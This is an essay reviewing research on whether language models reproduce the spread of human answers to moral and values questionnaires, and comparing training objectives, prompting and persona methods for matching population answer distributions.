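On some questions that divide people, GPT-3.5 gave almost no variety of answers. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) gave the model 14 surveys from a large replication project in psychology, running each about 1,000 times at the default temperature. In six of the surveys, at least 99 per cent of the runs gave the same answer to a central question on which people had disagreed. One of the six was the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Another was a moral foundations survey that first asked for the respondent's political orientation. Of 1,030 runs, 1,026 chose the most conservative option and the other four chose moderate. Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered as if these questions had a correct answer.

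In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the MFQ-2 questionnaire 1,000 times and compared its foundation scores with those of 3,902 people in 19 countries. The model's variance was 43 to 121 times smaller, depending on the foundation, so its standard deviation was about 7 to 11 times smaller. Pooling 19 countries increases the human variance, but this explains little of the gap, since the standard deviation of people's loyalty scores was 1.00 in New Zealand alone.

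Dillion and colleagues tested newer models by asking each one to rate every scenario 500 times. They also asked the models to state what percentage of people would choose each rating. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers.

| Model | 500 repeated ratings | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
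| Qwen3 32B | 0.63 | 0.55 (81 scenarios only) |

GPT-5's repeated ratings were only modestly closer to the human answers than GPT-3.5's, although its stated percentages were much closer. The distances reflect both how far a model's answers are shifted from the human ones and how much less they vary. The two columns differ in the question asked as well as the format, since the repeated prompt asked for the model's own rating and the other prompt asked about human participants.

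A second test removed that difference. It used 36 items on family and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme, which surveyed people in 32 countries. Dillion and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to answer as one randomly chosen participant in the pooled sample, and again repeated each question 500 times. The distance was 0.52, compared with 0.13 when the model stated percentages. GPT-4.1 could therefore describe the population's disagreement fairly well but did not reproduce it in its own answers.

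Giving Llama 3.3 70B the sex, age, education, religion and other details of 500 real respondents per country helped only partly. Its pooled answers were a distance of 0.37 from the human distribution, compared with 0.55 when it simply answered repeatedly and 0.24 when it stated percentages. Its answers for individual people had a correlation of only 0.28 with those people's actual answers.

Models also give a narrow range of answers to moral questions outside the standard questionnaires. *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* found that models varied little in how they judged statements ranking some animals below others or below humans, although people still debate these questions.

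### Dilemmas that divide people

Chatbot users are more likely to ask about a quarrel with a brother than to ask for a rating of loyalty. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested models on dilemmas of this kind. They started with 22,451 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. To reduce the risk that models had memorised the discussions, they had GPT-4o mini retell each post in neutral language and kept only the versions it no longer identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, about 32 per dilemma. Each judgement consisted of a verdict (acceptable or unacceptable) and an explanation.

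The researchers asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given. They measured the gap between the share of people and the share of model runs that answered "acceptable", which for two options is the total variation distance. The average gap was 0.23 to 0.25 for OpenAI's models and 0.29 to 0.34 for the others. Pooling the verdicts of all the models reduced the gap to 0.22. Giving the model a persona with an age and gender did not produce a smaller gap than OpenAI's models had without personas.

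The models' verdicts agreed well with people's when at least 90 per cent of people gave the same verdict, and agreement fell as people became more divided. On the most evenly split dilemmas, the gap was about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for the pooled verdicts. The models often gave one verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

Two trivial strategies show how large these gaps are. The dilemmas fall almost equally into five bands, from 50–60 per cent agreement among people to 90–100 per cent. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of about 0.45 in the most divided band and 0.05 in the most united one, or 0.25 on average. A model that flipped a coin for every verdict would have the reverse pattern and about the same average. OpenAI's models did about as well as either strategy. Any model that kept to a single verdict on each dilemma would also show the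 widening gap, even if it always chose the most popular verdict.

The models' explanations were similarly concentrated on a few values. Russo and colleagues used a classifier to find the values that each explanation appealed to, and grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. The ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of the mentions in the models' explanations but only 35.2 per cent in people's. Nine values appeared in both top tens, so the models mostly relied too heavily on values that people also mention often. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's.

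The researchers then tried to widen the models' range with a method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. Before each verdict, a program draws a few values at random, giving more weight to those that people often cite on the dilemma's topic. These values go into the prompt as priorities for the model to use in judging the case. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and on the most divided dilemmas from 0.31 to 0.05. The share of mentions going to the ten most common values dropped to 51.3 per cent.

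Some of this gain could come from randomness, since coin flips would also score 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas. But coin flips could not reach 0.08 overall, so the profiles must have moved the verdicts in roughly the right direction. More seriously, the researchers built the profiles from all the human explanations in the data set, including those for the dilemmas they tested. The method might do less well on new dilemmas or with people other than Reddit users.

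Profiles based on the moral foundations instead of the 60 values brought no improvement. Russo and colleagues suggest that the foundations are too broad to guide a verdict on a specific case. They estimated the weight of each foundation from the explanations, not from questionnaire answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about models matched to the MFQ-2.

### Estimates of other people's answers

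*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* is the study built on the 48-country survey. According to Dolan, the researchers asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to estimate how the average person in each country would rate each MFQ-2 statement. They asked every question ten times, collecting 103,680 estimates, and ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

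The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries, and they underestimated equality and purity in most countries, particularly less Western ones. The combined error across all six foundations was largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

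The underestimation of non-Western countries does not depend on English prompts or on moral foundations theory. It persisted in a nine-country follow-up that used local languages for both the survey and the prompts. The researchers also repeated the comparison with Morality-as-Cooperation, a theory that divides morality into seven ways of cooperating, such as helping family, returning favours and being brave. With data from 63 countries in 29 languages, they again found large errors for non-Western populations.

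The researchers compare this pattern to human stereotyping, in which people credit groups like their own with more virtue than others. A simpler explanation fits much of it. Western countries tend to score lower on the MFQ-2, so a model that predicted close to the world average for every country would overestimate Western scores and underestimate most others. Japan could help separate the two explanations because it is non-Western but scored very low in the 19-country study. A model that predicted near the average would overestimate Japan's scores, while one that rated non-Western people as less morally concerned would underestimate them. High scores in some countries may also partly reflect a habit of agreeing with statements, in which case the models underestimated that habit as well as people's moral concern.

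Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, tested directly for this lack of differentiation by giving the MFQ-2 to a small and a large version each of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, telling each model which of 19 countries to answer for, and collecting 50 answer sheets per country. For Mistral 7B, 34 of the 36 items showed no statistically significant difference between countries, compared with only two items for Qwen2.5 7B. Even a significant difference can be tiny when a model's answers hardly vary within a country, and it does not show that the model shifted its answers in the right direction.

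Larger models did not consistently match human answers better. Mistral's large model came much closer than its small one, but Qwen's small model came closer than its large one. All the models matched Japanese respondents poorly. The size of the errors is hard to interpret, because Münker reports an average difference of 4.335 points between Llama 70B and Japanese respondents, but answers on a 1-to-5 scale can differ by at most 4.

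All of these models are old. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested more recent ones in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, using 101 World Values Survey questions and covering 13 countries and seven languages. They first asked each question in English without naming a country. They then asked it in the country's survey language, after the user had said something such as "I am from Egypt", with an instruction to answer as if from that country, or with an instruction to predict how someone from there would answer. The table gives the average distance between the models' answers and the country's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

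| Model | No country named | User states country | Model answers as a local | Model predicts a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.343 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.312 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.366 | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.297 | 0.283 |

Prediction prompts brought three of the four models closest to the human answers. Changing the language without naming a country barely helped, and it moved three of the models slightly further from the human answers. The comparisons are not perfectly even because the models sometimes declined to answer. Gemini, for example, gave usable answers to only 79 per cent of the prediction prompts.

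These distances overstate how badly the models predict human answers, because the researchers compared a single answer with a whole distribution. In the invented population from the first section, the best single answer, 4, is still 0.26 from the distribution on this measure. So a model that gave the best single answer every time would still score about 0.26 on questions that divide people this much. The study measures how far the models' answers are from human answers, but it provides little evidence about whether the models can match the spread of human answers.

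Prediction prompts improved the models' answers most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and very little for Britain, Canada and the United States. Wedgwood and colleagues measured improvement over the default English answer, which was further from the Jordanian answers to begin with, so these results do not contradict the 48-country study. The models adjusted well on religion and poorly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for example, failed to predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. Newer models can evidently predict roughly how countries differ, but the study did not use the MFQ-2, so it cannot show whether the earlier errors on purity and equality persist.

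Not all models are most accurate for Western countries. In Dillion and colleagues' data on family values, GPT-4.1 estimated average answers most accurately for the United States, Italy and Hungary, but its estimates for Denmark, France and Japan were among its least accurate. Llama 3.3 70B was most accurate for India and South Africa.

### What could explain the errors

One possible explanation is the training text, much of which is in English and comes from Western countries. A model trained on little text by Moroccans has to infer their views from text by others. Dolan reports that estimates may be more accurate for countries with greater press freedom, which is consistent with this explanation. But more local text is not enough by itself. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested specialised Arabic, Hindi and Russian models on the matching countries, and none predicted local answers better than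 GPT-5.4 or Gemini. The Arabic model's predictions were further from the human answers than its default answers were. However, the Arabic and Russian models had only 8 billion parameters each, and their small size may have cancelled out the benefit of local text.

Gaps in the training text are a poor explanation for why models' answers vary less than people's. The internet includes people on every side of the trolley problem, and GPT-4.1 could estimate the distribution of human answers on family values much more accurately than it could sample from it.

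Preference training explains the narrowness better. If human raters prefer one answer, a model earns the highest reward by giving it every time, even when many people would answer differently. The most direct evidence is that Jang and colleagues found three open models were worse at sampling than their base models. That comparison covers all the training that turned the base models into assistants, so it does not isolate the effect of preference training.

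The evidence for displacement is weaker. In Kirgis's data, models from the same company clustered together, as they would if each company's preference training changed their answers in its own way. But each company also chooses its own training text, and Kirgis acknowledges that the study cannot identify the cause. Kirgis suggests that models may score low on loyalty because it often conflicts with honesty, which companies deliberately train for. The explanation could also differ by foundation, with purity low because of the training text and loyalty low because of preference training.

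Prompt format also affects the measurements. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgements, and concluded that earlier findings about these judgements did not hold up. Kirgis used a single rating format, so some of the displacement Kirgis found could be caused by that format.

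The response format also affects the spread of a model's answers. Abdurahman and colleagues compare repeated sampling to asking one person the same question many times, which would not show how a population disagrees. Researchers studying what a model has learned about people therefore have good reason to ask it what percentage of people would choose each answer, but narrow answers from a deployed model are still a problem.

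The studies separate what models can report about human disagreement from how they answer, but they don't cleanly separate the effects of training text and preference training. A better experiment would give the same questionnaire to one model before and after preference training, in several formats and languages, and compare both versions with individual human answers. If the average answer changed between versions, preference training would be responsible for at least part of the displacement. If the base model already had the error, the developer would have to look for the cause in the training text.

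## Training a model towards the reference distribution

Training meant to widen the range of a model's answers can narrow it if the developer picks the wrong reward. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An intuitive score for an answer is the share of the reference population who gave it. In the invented population that rated the item about defending one's country, the shares for answers 1 to 5 were 10, 15, 20, 30 and 25 per cent, so a 4 would score 0.30 and a 1 would score 0.10.

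### Why rewarding common answers fails

Let p(y) be the human share for answer y, and q(y) the probability that the model gives it. The model's expected reward is:

R = Σ q(y) p(y)

The expected reward is linear in the model's probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from answer 5 to answer 4 always adds 0.0005, however often the model already answers 4. The expected reward is therefore highest, at 0.30, when the model answers 4 every time. A model that matches the population gets 0.225, only slightly more than the 0.20 it would get by answering at random.

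The reward would pull even a perfectly matched model away from the human distribution. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more frequent when its reward is higher than the model's current average reward. For a perfectly matched model that average is 0.225, so answers 4 and 5 become more frequent and 1, 2 and 3 become rarer. Once the average passes 0.25, answer 5 declines too. The developer ends up with single-target alignment despite starting from data on human disagreement.

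Rewarding the model for agreeing with a randomly drawn respondent has the same flaw, because the chance of agreement is the same sum. Describing the respondent to the model does not help much. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* that rewards for exact agreement push a model towards the most frequent human response. If the prompt describes a retired Catholic farmer, the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the most common answer among people who fit that description.

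### Objectives that a match optimises

The standard remedy is to minimise the cross-entropy between the human shares and the model's probabilities:

L = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

The logarithm heavily penalises a model that gives little probability to an answer many people chose. With natural logarithms, the loss for the example is 1.54 at a perfect match and 1.61 for random answers. It is 3.24 for a model that answers 4 in 96 per cent of conversations and gives each of the other answers in 1 per cent. L exceeds its minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), which is zero only when q equals p.

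A developer can compute this cross-entropy loss from the full set of shares or from one respondent's answer at a time, because the average over respondents is the same. Answers from randomly chosen respondents are therefore good training data for cross-entropy, although they don't work for the agreement reward.

Cross-entropy needs the probability of each answer, which is hard to get when a model reasons at length first. Reinforcement learning needs only the finished answers. One reward that works is the logarithm of the human share, combined with a bonus for entropy, which measures how spread out the model's answers are:

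J = Σ q(y) log p(y) + β H(q), where H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y)

When the bonus has the same weight as the reward (β = 1), J equals −Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)). This is the negative of another Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is largest when q = p. For other weights, the best q(y) is proportional to p(y) raised to the power 1/β, as the table shows.

| Weight of entropy bonus | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
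| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 10% | 18% | 40% | 28% |
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| 2 | 14% | 18% | 20% | 25% | 23% |

Without the entropy bonus, taking logarithms changes nothing, because the reward is still linear in q. Developers should also check their software's defaults, because many reinforcement-learning programs penalise a model for moving away from its starting version instead of rewarding entropy. With a penalty weight of 1, the best q(y) is proportional to p(y) times the starting model's probability of y, so the starting model's biases remain.

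Another option is to reward each answer by the human share minus the model's current share, p(y) − q(y). If the model answers 4 in 90 per cent of conversations and 5 in the rest, a 4 earns −0.60, a 5 earns 0.15 and a 3 would earn 0.20. When the shares match, every answer earns 0 and the reward stops changing the model. The program has to keep updating q(y), because a fixed set of rewards would again favour a single answer.

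This reward works poorly for models whose answers barely vary, which are the models that need it most. A model that answers 4 every time gets a reward of −0.70 every time, and it never produces a 3, which could get a higher reward. Ma and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, and they note that the model learns nothing when the rewards are identical. A developer could first use some cross-entropy training to make the model's answers more varied.

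Changing the temperature cannot replace this training. At temperature T, the model's probabilities become proportional to q(y) raised to the power 1/T. Raising probabilities to the same positive power preserves their order, so if a model answers 5 in 60 per cent of conversations and 4 in 20 per cent, no temperature will make 4 the more common answer. Changing the temperature can match the human distribution only when the model's distribution is a sharpened or flattened version of it. The second row of the table, for example, becomes an exact match at a temperature of 2. Even then, a single temperature would have to suit every item in the questionnaire.

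### Testing the choice of target

Suh and colleagues compared these objectives by training Llama 2 7B on American opinion polls and changing only the target. Training on each group's most common answer gave an average Wasserstein distance of 0.163 from the human answers to new questions, only slightly below the 0.173 without training. Training on the share of each group that chose each answer reduced the distance to 0.106. Repeating each answer in the training data in proportion to its frequency worked almost as well, with a distance of 0.107 at 100 copies per question.

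Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Align*, compared a wider range of methods. They trained models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, with prompts describing a person's country, gender, education, place of residence and marital status. For 11 of the countries they tested the models on a different survey, the International Social Survey Programme. The alignment score is 100 for a perfect match and falls with the Wasserstein distance. These are the scores for prompts that gave one trait besides the country:

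| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.25 | 78.33 |
| Reward equal to the human share | 80.42 | 76.16 |
| Preference for the commoner of two answers | 81.56 | 77.84 |
| Commonest answer only | 80.30 | 79.51 |
| Log human share minus log current share | 83.85 | 77.90 |
| Cross-entropy on the full shares | 84.49 | not reported |
| ACE-Align | 85.87 | 83.54 |

For Llama, the frequency reward lowered alignment by 0.83 points, while a second reward, which took account of the model's current answers, raised it by 2.60. Averaged over the model's own answers, the second reward equals the log-frequency reward plus an equally weighted entropy bonus, so in theory it should work. But the researchers trained with PPO for the first reward and GRPO for the second, so the difference may not be entirely due to the reward. Qwen did worse with either reward than with no training. The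 second reward still beat the frequency reward on both models, but this is only modest support for the theory.

The preference pairs also fail, because they record only which of two answers is more common. A split of 30 to 25 per cent therefore produces the same training example as a split of 90 to 5.

The researchers' own method, ACE-Align, first trains the model on the most common answer for each detailed persona and then on the differences between personas. For instance, it compares rural and urban respondents who are otherwise alike, and trains the model to shift its answers by as much as theirs differ when "urban" is changed to "rural" in the prompt. ACE-Align scored 1.38 points higher than cross-entropy training on the full answer shares, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Some groups contained only ten respondents,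 so the differences the model learned from must have included a lot of sampling error.

### Low divergence without group differences

A model can match human answers closely on average yet fail to distinguish between groups, as Ma and colleagues showed with Qwen3-4B and two waves of Pew's American surveys. Each prompt described a real respondent by up to 12 traits, such as age, religion and party. The researchers tested the models on the same 174 questions with respondents kept out of training.

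The researchers' most useful comparison is the "blind marginal", which uses no model and draws each simulated person's answer from the question's overall distribution, regardless of who the person is. To test whether a method captured group differences, they subtracted the overall share choosing each answer from each group's share, did the same for the method's answers, and correlated the two sets of differences.

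| Method | Individual answers correct | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Correlation of group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind marginal | 46.4% | 0.0071 | 0.00 |
| No training | 39.9% | 0.1688 | 0.22 |
| Cross-entropy | 47.2% | 0.0075 | 0.08 |
| Reward for the exact answer | 51.6% | 0.1036 | 0.30 |
| Exact answer plus share gap | 52.4% | 0.0679 | 0.33 |

Cross-entropy training reduced the divergence by more than 95 per cent, but the blind marginal, which uses no information about the respondents, did slightly better. Most American groups evidently answer most of these questions much as the whole sample does, so ignoring group differences adds little divergence. The model trained with cross-entropy also captured those differences less well than the untrained model did. On 65 new questions, it again had the lowest divergence of the trained models (0.031) and a low correlation (0.06).

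Whether this counts as failure depends on the reference population. A developer who wants one model to match a whole country has got almost exactly that, but the low divergence is misleading if the model should answer differently for Catholics and atheists.

The experiment does not show that cross-entropy training generally erases group differences. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this model also differed from the others in its prompt, starting point and training schedule. The targets may have contributed as well, because they blurred the differences between groups. A prompt might describe a Republican woman of 70, but the target was the distribution for only one of her groups, which the program picked at random. Suh and colleagues named a single group in each prompt, and their model came closer to the human answers for all 22 groups. Its predictions also differed by education level in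 roughly the way the real answers did.

Adding the share-gap reward to the exact-answer reward improved all three measures on these questions, but the resulting model was still much further from the human shares than the blind marginal. The exact-answer reward, which had equal weight, probably explains part of this. If the model knows nothing about the respondent, answer y in the country example receives p(y) for agreement plus p(y) − q(y) for the gap. Training stops changing the model when 2p(y) − q(y) is the same for every answer. This happens when the model's shares of answers 1 to 5 are 0, 10, 20, 40 and 30 per cent, so it never answers 1, although a tenth of the population does.

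### Fine-tuning on survey data

Suh and colleagues built the larger of the two main training sets from 3,229 Pew survey questions. With the best prompting method, Llama 3 70B's answers to new questions were at a distance of 0.138 from human answers, and training reduced this to 0.094. Uniform answers would have scored 0.178, and resampling the human respondents gave a lower limit of 0.031. Training therefore closed a little over 40 per cent of the gap between prompting and that limit. Training the three smaller models on a random quarter of the data achieved 72 to 78 per cent of the improvement from the full set. For one of these, Mistral 7B, the researchers estimated that 25 times more data would reduce the distance only from 0.096 to about 0.07.

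Most of these experiments started from base models, whereas companies deploy models already trained as assistants. The chat version of Llama 2 7B started much further from the human answers (0.308) than the base version but ended almost as close (0.109 against 0.106). On questions from a different survey organisation, the gap between them was larger (0.148 against 0.121).

The cross-entropy method that Luo and colleagues tested comes from *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Cao, Liu and colleagues trained seven models on 150 World Values Survey questions in 46 countries, then tested them on new questions, new countries or both. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, average similarity to the human answers (1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence) rose from 0.613 to 0.823.

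When each test prompt named a randomly chosen country, the trained model still scored 0.786, so more than four-fifths of the improvement did not depend on which country was named. The model had mostly learned how people in general spread their answers over a scale. That is valuable for a model that used to give the same answer every time, but it is not evidence of cultural knowledge.

When a developer already has human answers to a question, training a model on them may add very little. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* compares trained models with simply reporting the share of each answer in the training sample. Across five surveys, the Wasserstein distance between the sample's shares and those in the full data averaged 0.135. Training two Qwen models on the sample reduced this only to about 0.12, and a trained Llama 3 8B did slightly worse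 than the sample.

The study's own method adds a second stage that pools information across groups. If young people differ from middle-aged people in a similar way in every region, this stage can use that pattern to correct a noisy figure for one small group. The method reduced the distance to between 0.103 and 0.113, depending on the model. Like partial pooling, it could smooth away a small group's unusual views.

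Pham and colleagues built a system for questions that have no human answers yet. It looks up related World Values Survey items with known answers in the same country and predicts the new distribution from those. They trained it with rewards based on survey data, and it reduced Jensen–Shannon divergence by up to 44 per cent on average compared with strong alternatives.

### Correcting or mixing answers without retraining

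Developers can also adjust a model's outputs without changing the model. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) fitted a regression that converts the share a model gives to an answer into an estimate of the human share, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. Across 15 models and three surveys, this raised alignment by an average of 16.3 points out of 100. Most of the improvement was in distributions built from a handful of sampled answers. When the model output the percentages directly, the average gain was about 5 points.

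Between one and ten example distributions were usually enough, because the regression learns a simple rule, such as shrinking large shares. But if the model gives two answers equal shares, the rule corrects them equally, even if people strongly prefer one. Corrections that improve alignment on average can also reduce it for particular groups. With stated percentages, average alignment with Central Africans rose from 69.7 to 81.1, but alignment with Northern Europeans fell from 86.2 to 84.1.

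The regression corrects an estimate without changing the chatbot's behaviour. To apply the correction in a deployed model, a developer would need a separate program that recognises the question, randomly selects an answer according to the corrected shares and prompts the model to give it.

A developer can also produce variety by giving the model many persona prompts and taking a weighted average of the answer frequencies, as when combining several groups into one target. This mixture can match a divided population even if each persona never varies its answer, as long as the right proportion of personas gives each answer. For a chatbot, the developer could draw one persona at random for each conversation. The Norwegian study used a single persona, which was not meant to reproduce the spread of human answers.

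*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built such mixtures without survey answers. For each question, a language model chose relevant traits, such as religion or education, in addition to age and gender. The researchers combined these traits into groups using public statistics, and a model wrote a persona and several different perspectives for each group. They averaged the answer probabilities over the perspectives. On 2,088 questions and 131 countries, the Jensen–Shannon distance was between 0.267 and 0.287 for four models, compared with 0.322 to 0.418 when they named only the country.

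Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by population, and favouring small groups worked about as well as equal weights. This is odd for a method meant to represent a population. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for the larger groups, which helps explain the result. Much of the benefit may also come from averaging many different prompts, which spreads the answers out whether or not the personas are accurate.

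The mixtures also beat Cao and colleagues' training method on new questions for three of four models. But on one of them, Qwen2.5 7B, training had made the model much worse than plain prompting (0.539 against 0.394, where lower is better), so that comparison mainly shows that the training method can fail. On Mistral 7B, where training worked, it easily beat the mixtures, 0.217 to 0.292.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* builds personas from descriptions of people's values instead of demographic traits, which it treats as only indirect signs of what people value. It samples these descriptions from a population's survey answers.

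### Training on a short moral questionnaire

Almost all the evidence on training comes from opinion and values surveys, and no published study appears to have trained a model on the distribution of human answers to a moral foundations questionnaire. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) suggested using human feedback to make models' questionnaire answers more like those of human populations, but left this to future research. Like Andersen and Dichas, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) used a moral questionnaire (the MFQ-2) only to measure the effects of steering.

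The nearest substitute for a moral questionnaire is the World Values Survey. Luo and colleagues list 240 of its questions, of which 23 concern ethical values. Cao and colleagues used the questions on religious and ethical values for validation rather than training. So it is uncertain how well any of these results carry over to moral questionnaires.

For one population, the MFQ-2 target consists of only 144 numbers, four independent shares for each of 36 items. The small add-on matrices that Suh and colleagues trained in Llama 2 7B contain about 4 million adjustable parameters. A model can easily memorise the shares without changing how it answers any other moral question. A table and a random number generator could reproduce these shares without a language model.

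Cross-entropy training makes most sense when the questionnaire is a small part of a large set of survey questions about the same population. The model can then learn from thousands of questions, and the developer can keep most or all of the moral items for testing. Training on the questionnaire alone can show that the loss works, but not that the model has acquired the population's moral outlook. If the model is trained on each respondent's complete answer sheet, with earlier answers visible, it could also learn which answers tend to occur together.

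The share-gap reward suits models that reason before they answer, and a short questionnaire makes it easier to compute. Ma and colleagues had 174 questions but only 16 prompts in each batch, so they had to estimate the model's current shares from a running average over many batches. With 36 items, a developer can ask each one 100 times and measure the current shares directly from the 3,600 answers. A model trained with this reward can still memorise the items.

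A regression needs so few examples that a developer could fit it on five or ten items and test it on the rest. It is a good way to estimate how a population would answer, provided the developer checks each group separately. A persona mixture with fixed weights uses no human answers to the questionnaire, so it cannot memorise them, and the developer can test it on all 36 items. This makes it the safest starting point when the questionnaire is the only data available. If the developer instead fits the weights of several hundred personas to the 144 shares, the mixture could memorise them.

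### Holding out items, instruments and populations

To find out whether a model has learned more than the training answers, the developer has to test it on answers it has not seen. With the MFQ-2, the developer can train on 30 items and test on six, one from each foundation. Doing this six times, with a newly trained model and a different six test items each time, tests every item once. The developer should use separate validation items to choose settings such as the number of passes through the training data, because choosing them on the test items would turn those items into training data.

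Testing a model on held-out questions can be too easy if their wording is similar to that of the training questions. Suh and colleagues measured how close their training and test questions were in meaning and looked for near-duplicates. In a moral questionnaire, items in the same foundation resemble one another by design. A model that has learned the distribution of answers to the chastity item may do well on the item about virginity before marriage without having learned anything broader. A stricter test holds out a whole foundation, for example by training on the other five and testing on purity.

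Testing on another instrument is stricter still, because the wording, the answer scale and the concerns all change. Suh and colleagues trained on Pew's polls and tested on the General Social Survey, where the distance for Llama 3 70B was 0.096, compared with 0.160 for the best prompt. A developer who trains on the MFQ-2 could test on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale or the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Ideally the same people would have answered both questionnaires, since otherwise a difference between samples can look like a failure of the model. Data from the mostly American group who completed both versions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire could be used for such a test, though the concerns would overlap, since both versions ask about chastity.

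Models usually predict answers better for new populations than for new questions. Cao and colleagues' Llama model scored 0.881 on familiar questions in African countries it had not trained on, but 0.777 on new questions in familiar countries. People in different countries often answer the same question in broadly similar ways, so a model that has learned the shares for one set of countries can already guess them well for another. The developer should therefore hold out countries and questions together, and report what a simple average of the training countries would score.

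The developer also has to make sure that no respondent appears in both the training and test data. Ma and colleagues assigned people to one or the other by panel number, so nobody in the test on familiar questions had contributed to training through another wave of the survey. The published MFQ-2 collections seem to share thousands of respondents, so developers who use them need to take the same precaution.

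The results should be reported alongside the scores of a uniform distribution, the blind marginal, the training sample's own shares, and the trained model when given the wrong country's name. Suppose training reduces the average distance from 0.20 to 0.02 on the 30 training items, but only from 0.20 to 0.19 on the six other items. The model has then memorized the answer distributions for the training items, and a report that gave only the first result would make this look like a nearly perfect match with the population's moral views.

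## What a matched model does outside the questionnaire

A model that passes the hardest held-out test has only chosen among numbered options. Users ask for advice, and each sees one reply rather than the full distribution. Matching could fail them if the model's advice has little to do with its ratings. It could also fail them if the advice follows the ratings faithfully, because each user could still get a single opinion with no sign that many people disagree.

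### Training on opinions and testing on other tasks

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, looked for effects of matching well beyond the training questions. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a very small model, on 70 per cent of 1,506 questions from Pew's American surveys, using cross-entropy on the share of people who chose each lettered option. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers.

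| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| The best temperature for each question, chosen using the human answers | 0.11 |
| Training, on familiar questions | 0.12 |
| Training, on new questions | 0.13 |

The training carried over almost completely to new questions. But just making the model less certain with a single temperature setting, which contains no information about any particular question, achieved more than half of the same improvement (0.05 out of 0.09).

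Jo then sorted a larger collection of Pew questions into eight topics, such as religion, gender and trust in institutions, trained a model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. With one exception, training on one topic improved the match on the others. The largest gains were between obviously related topics: from COVID-19 to trust, from politics to trust, and from technology companies to the culture surrounding technology. Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely two topics are related. That explains why some gains were larger than others. But the model may also have learned, like Cao and colleagues' model, how people in general spread their answers, which would improve the match on any topic. Training a model on the same questions, with the human shares shuffled between them, would help to separate the two explanations.

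Jo also gave the trained model MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. In nearly all of the 15 subjects that Jo reports, the model gave fewer correct answers than before training, and gave them with less confidence. Jo suspects that training the model on opinion questions with lettered answers disrupted how it answers lettered questions in general. If so, it learned to divide its probability among A, B, C and D even when one of them is right.

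Jo also asked the model eight open questions, 100 times each, including what it thought about the death penalty and universal healthcare. Although training had moved the model's survey answers much closer to Americans', its written replies showed no discernible difference from the original model's. Jo expected this, because the training had changed only which answer letter the model chose. This is the study's most discouraging result for anyone who hopes to set a chatbot's values by matching survey answers. However, Jo looked for general trends and did not count how many replies took each side, so the study could have missed a modest shift. The same training might also change a larger model's written opinions more.

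A second model, which Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, changed in other ways. The show asks 100 people to name, for example, something people read besides books. Training on a tenth of 8,714 such questions reduced the total variation distance on new questions only from about 0.74 to 0.67. This model did better on the general-knowledge test, but it left about a third of its short stories unfinished, and its jokes stopped before the punchline. Learning to give answers of one or two words probably taught it to stop early. A developer who checked only the match with human answers would have missed all these changes.

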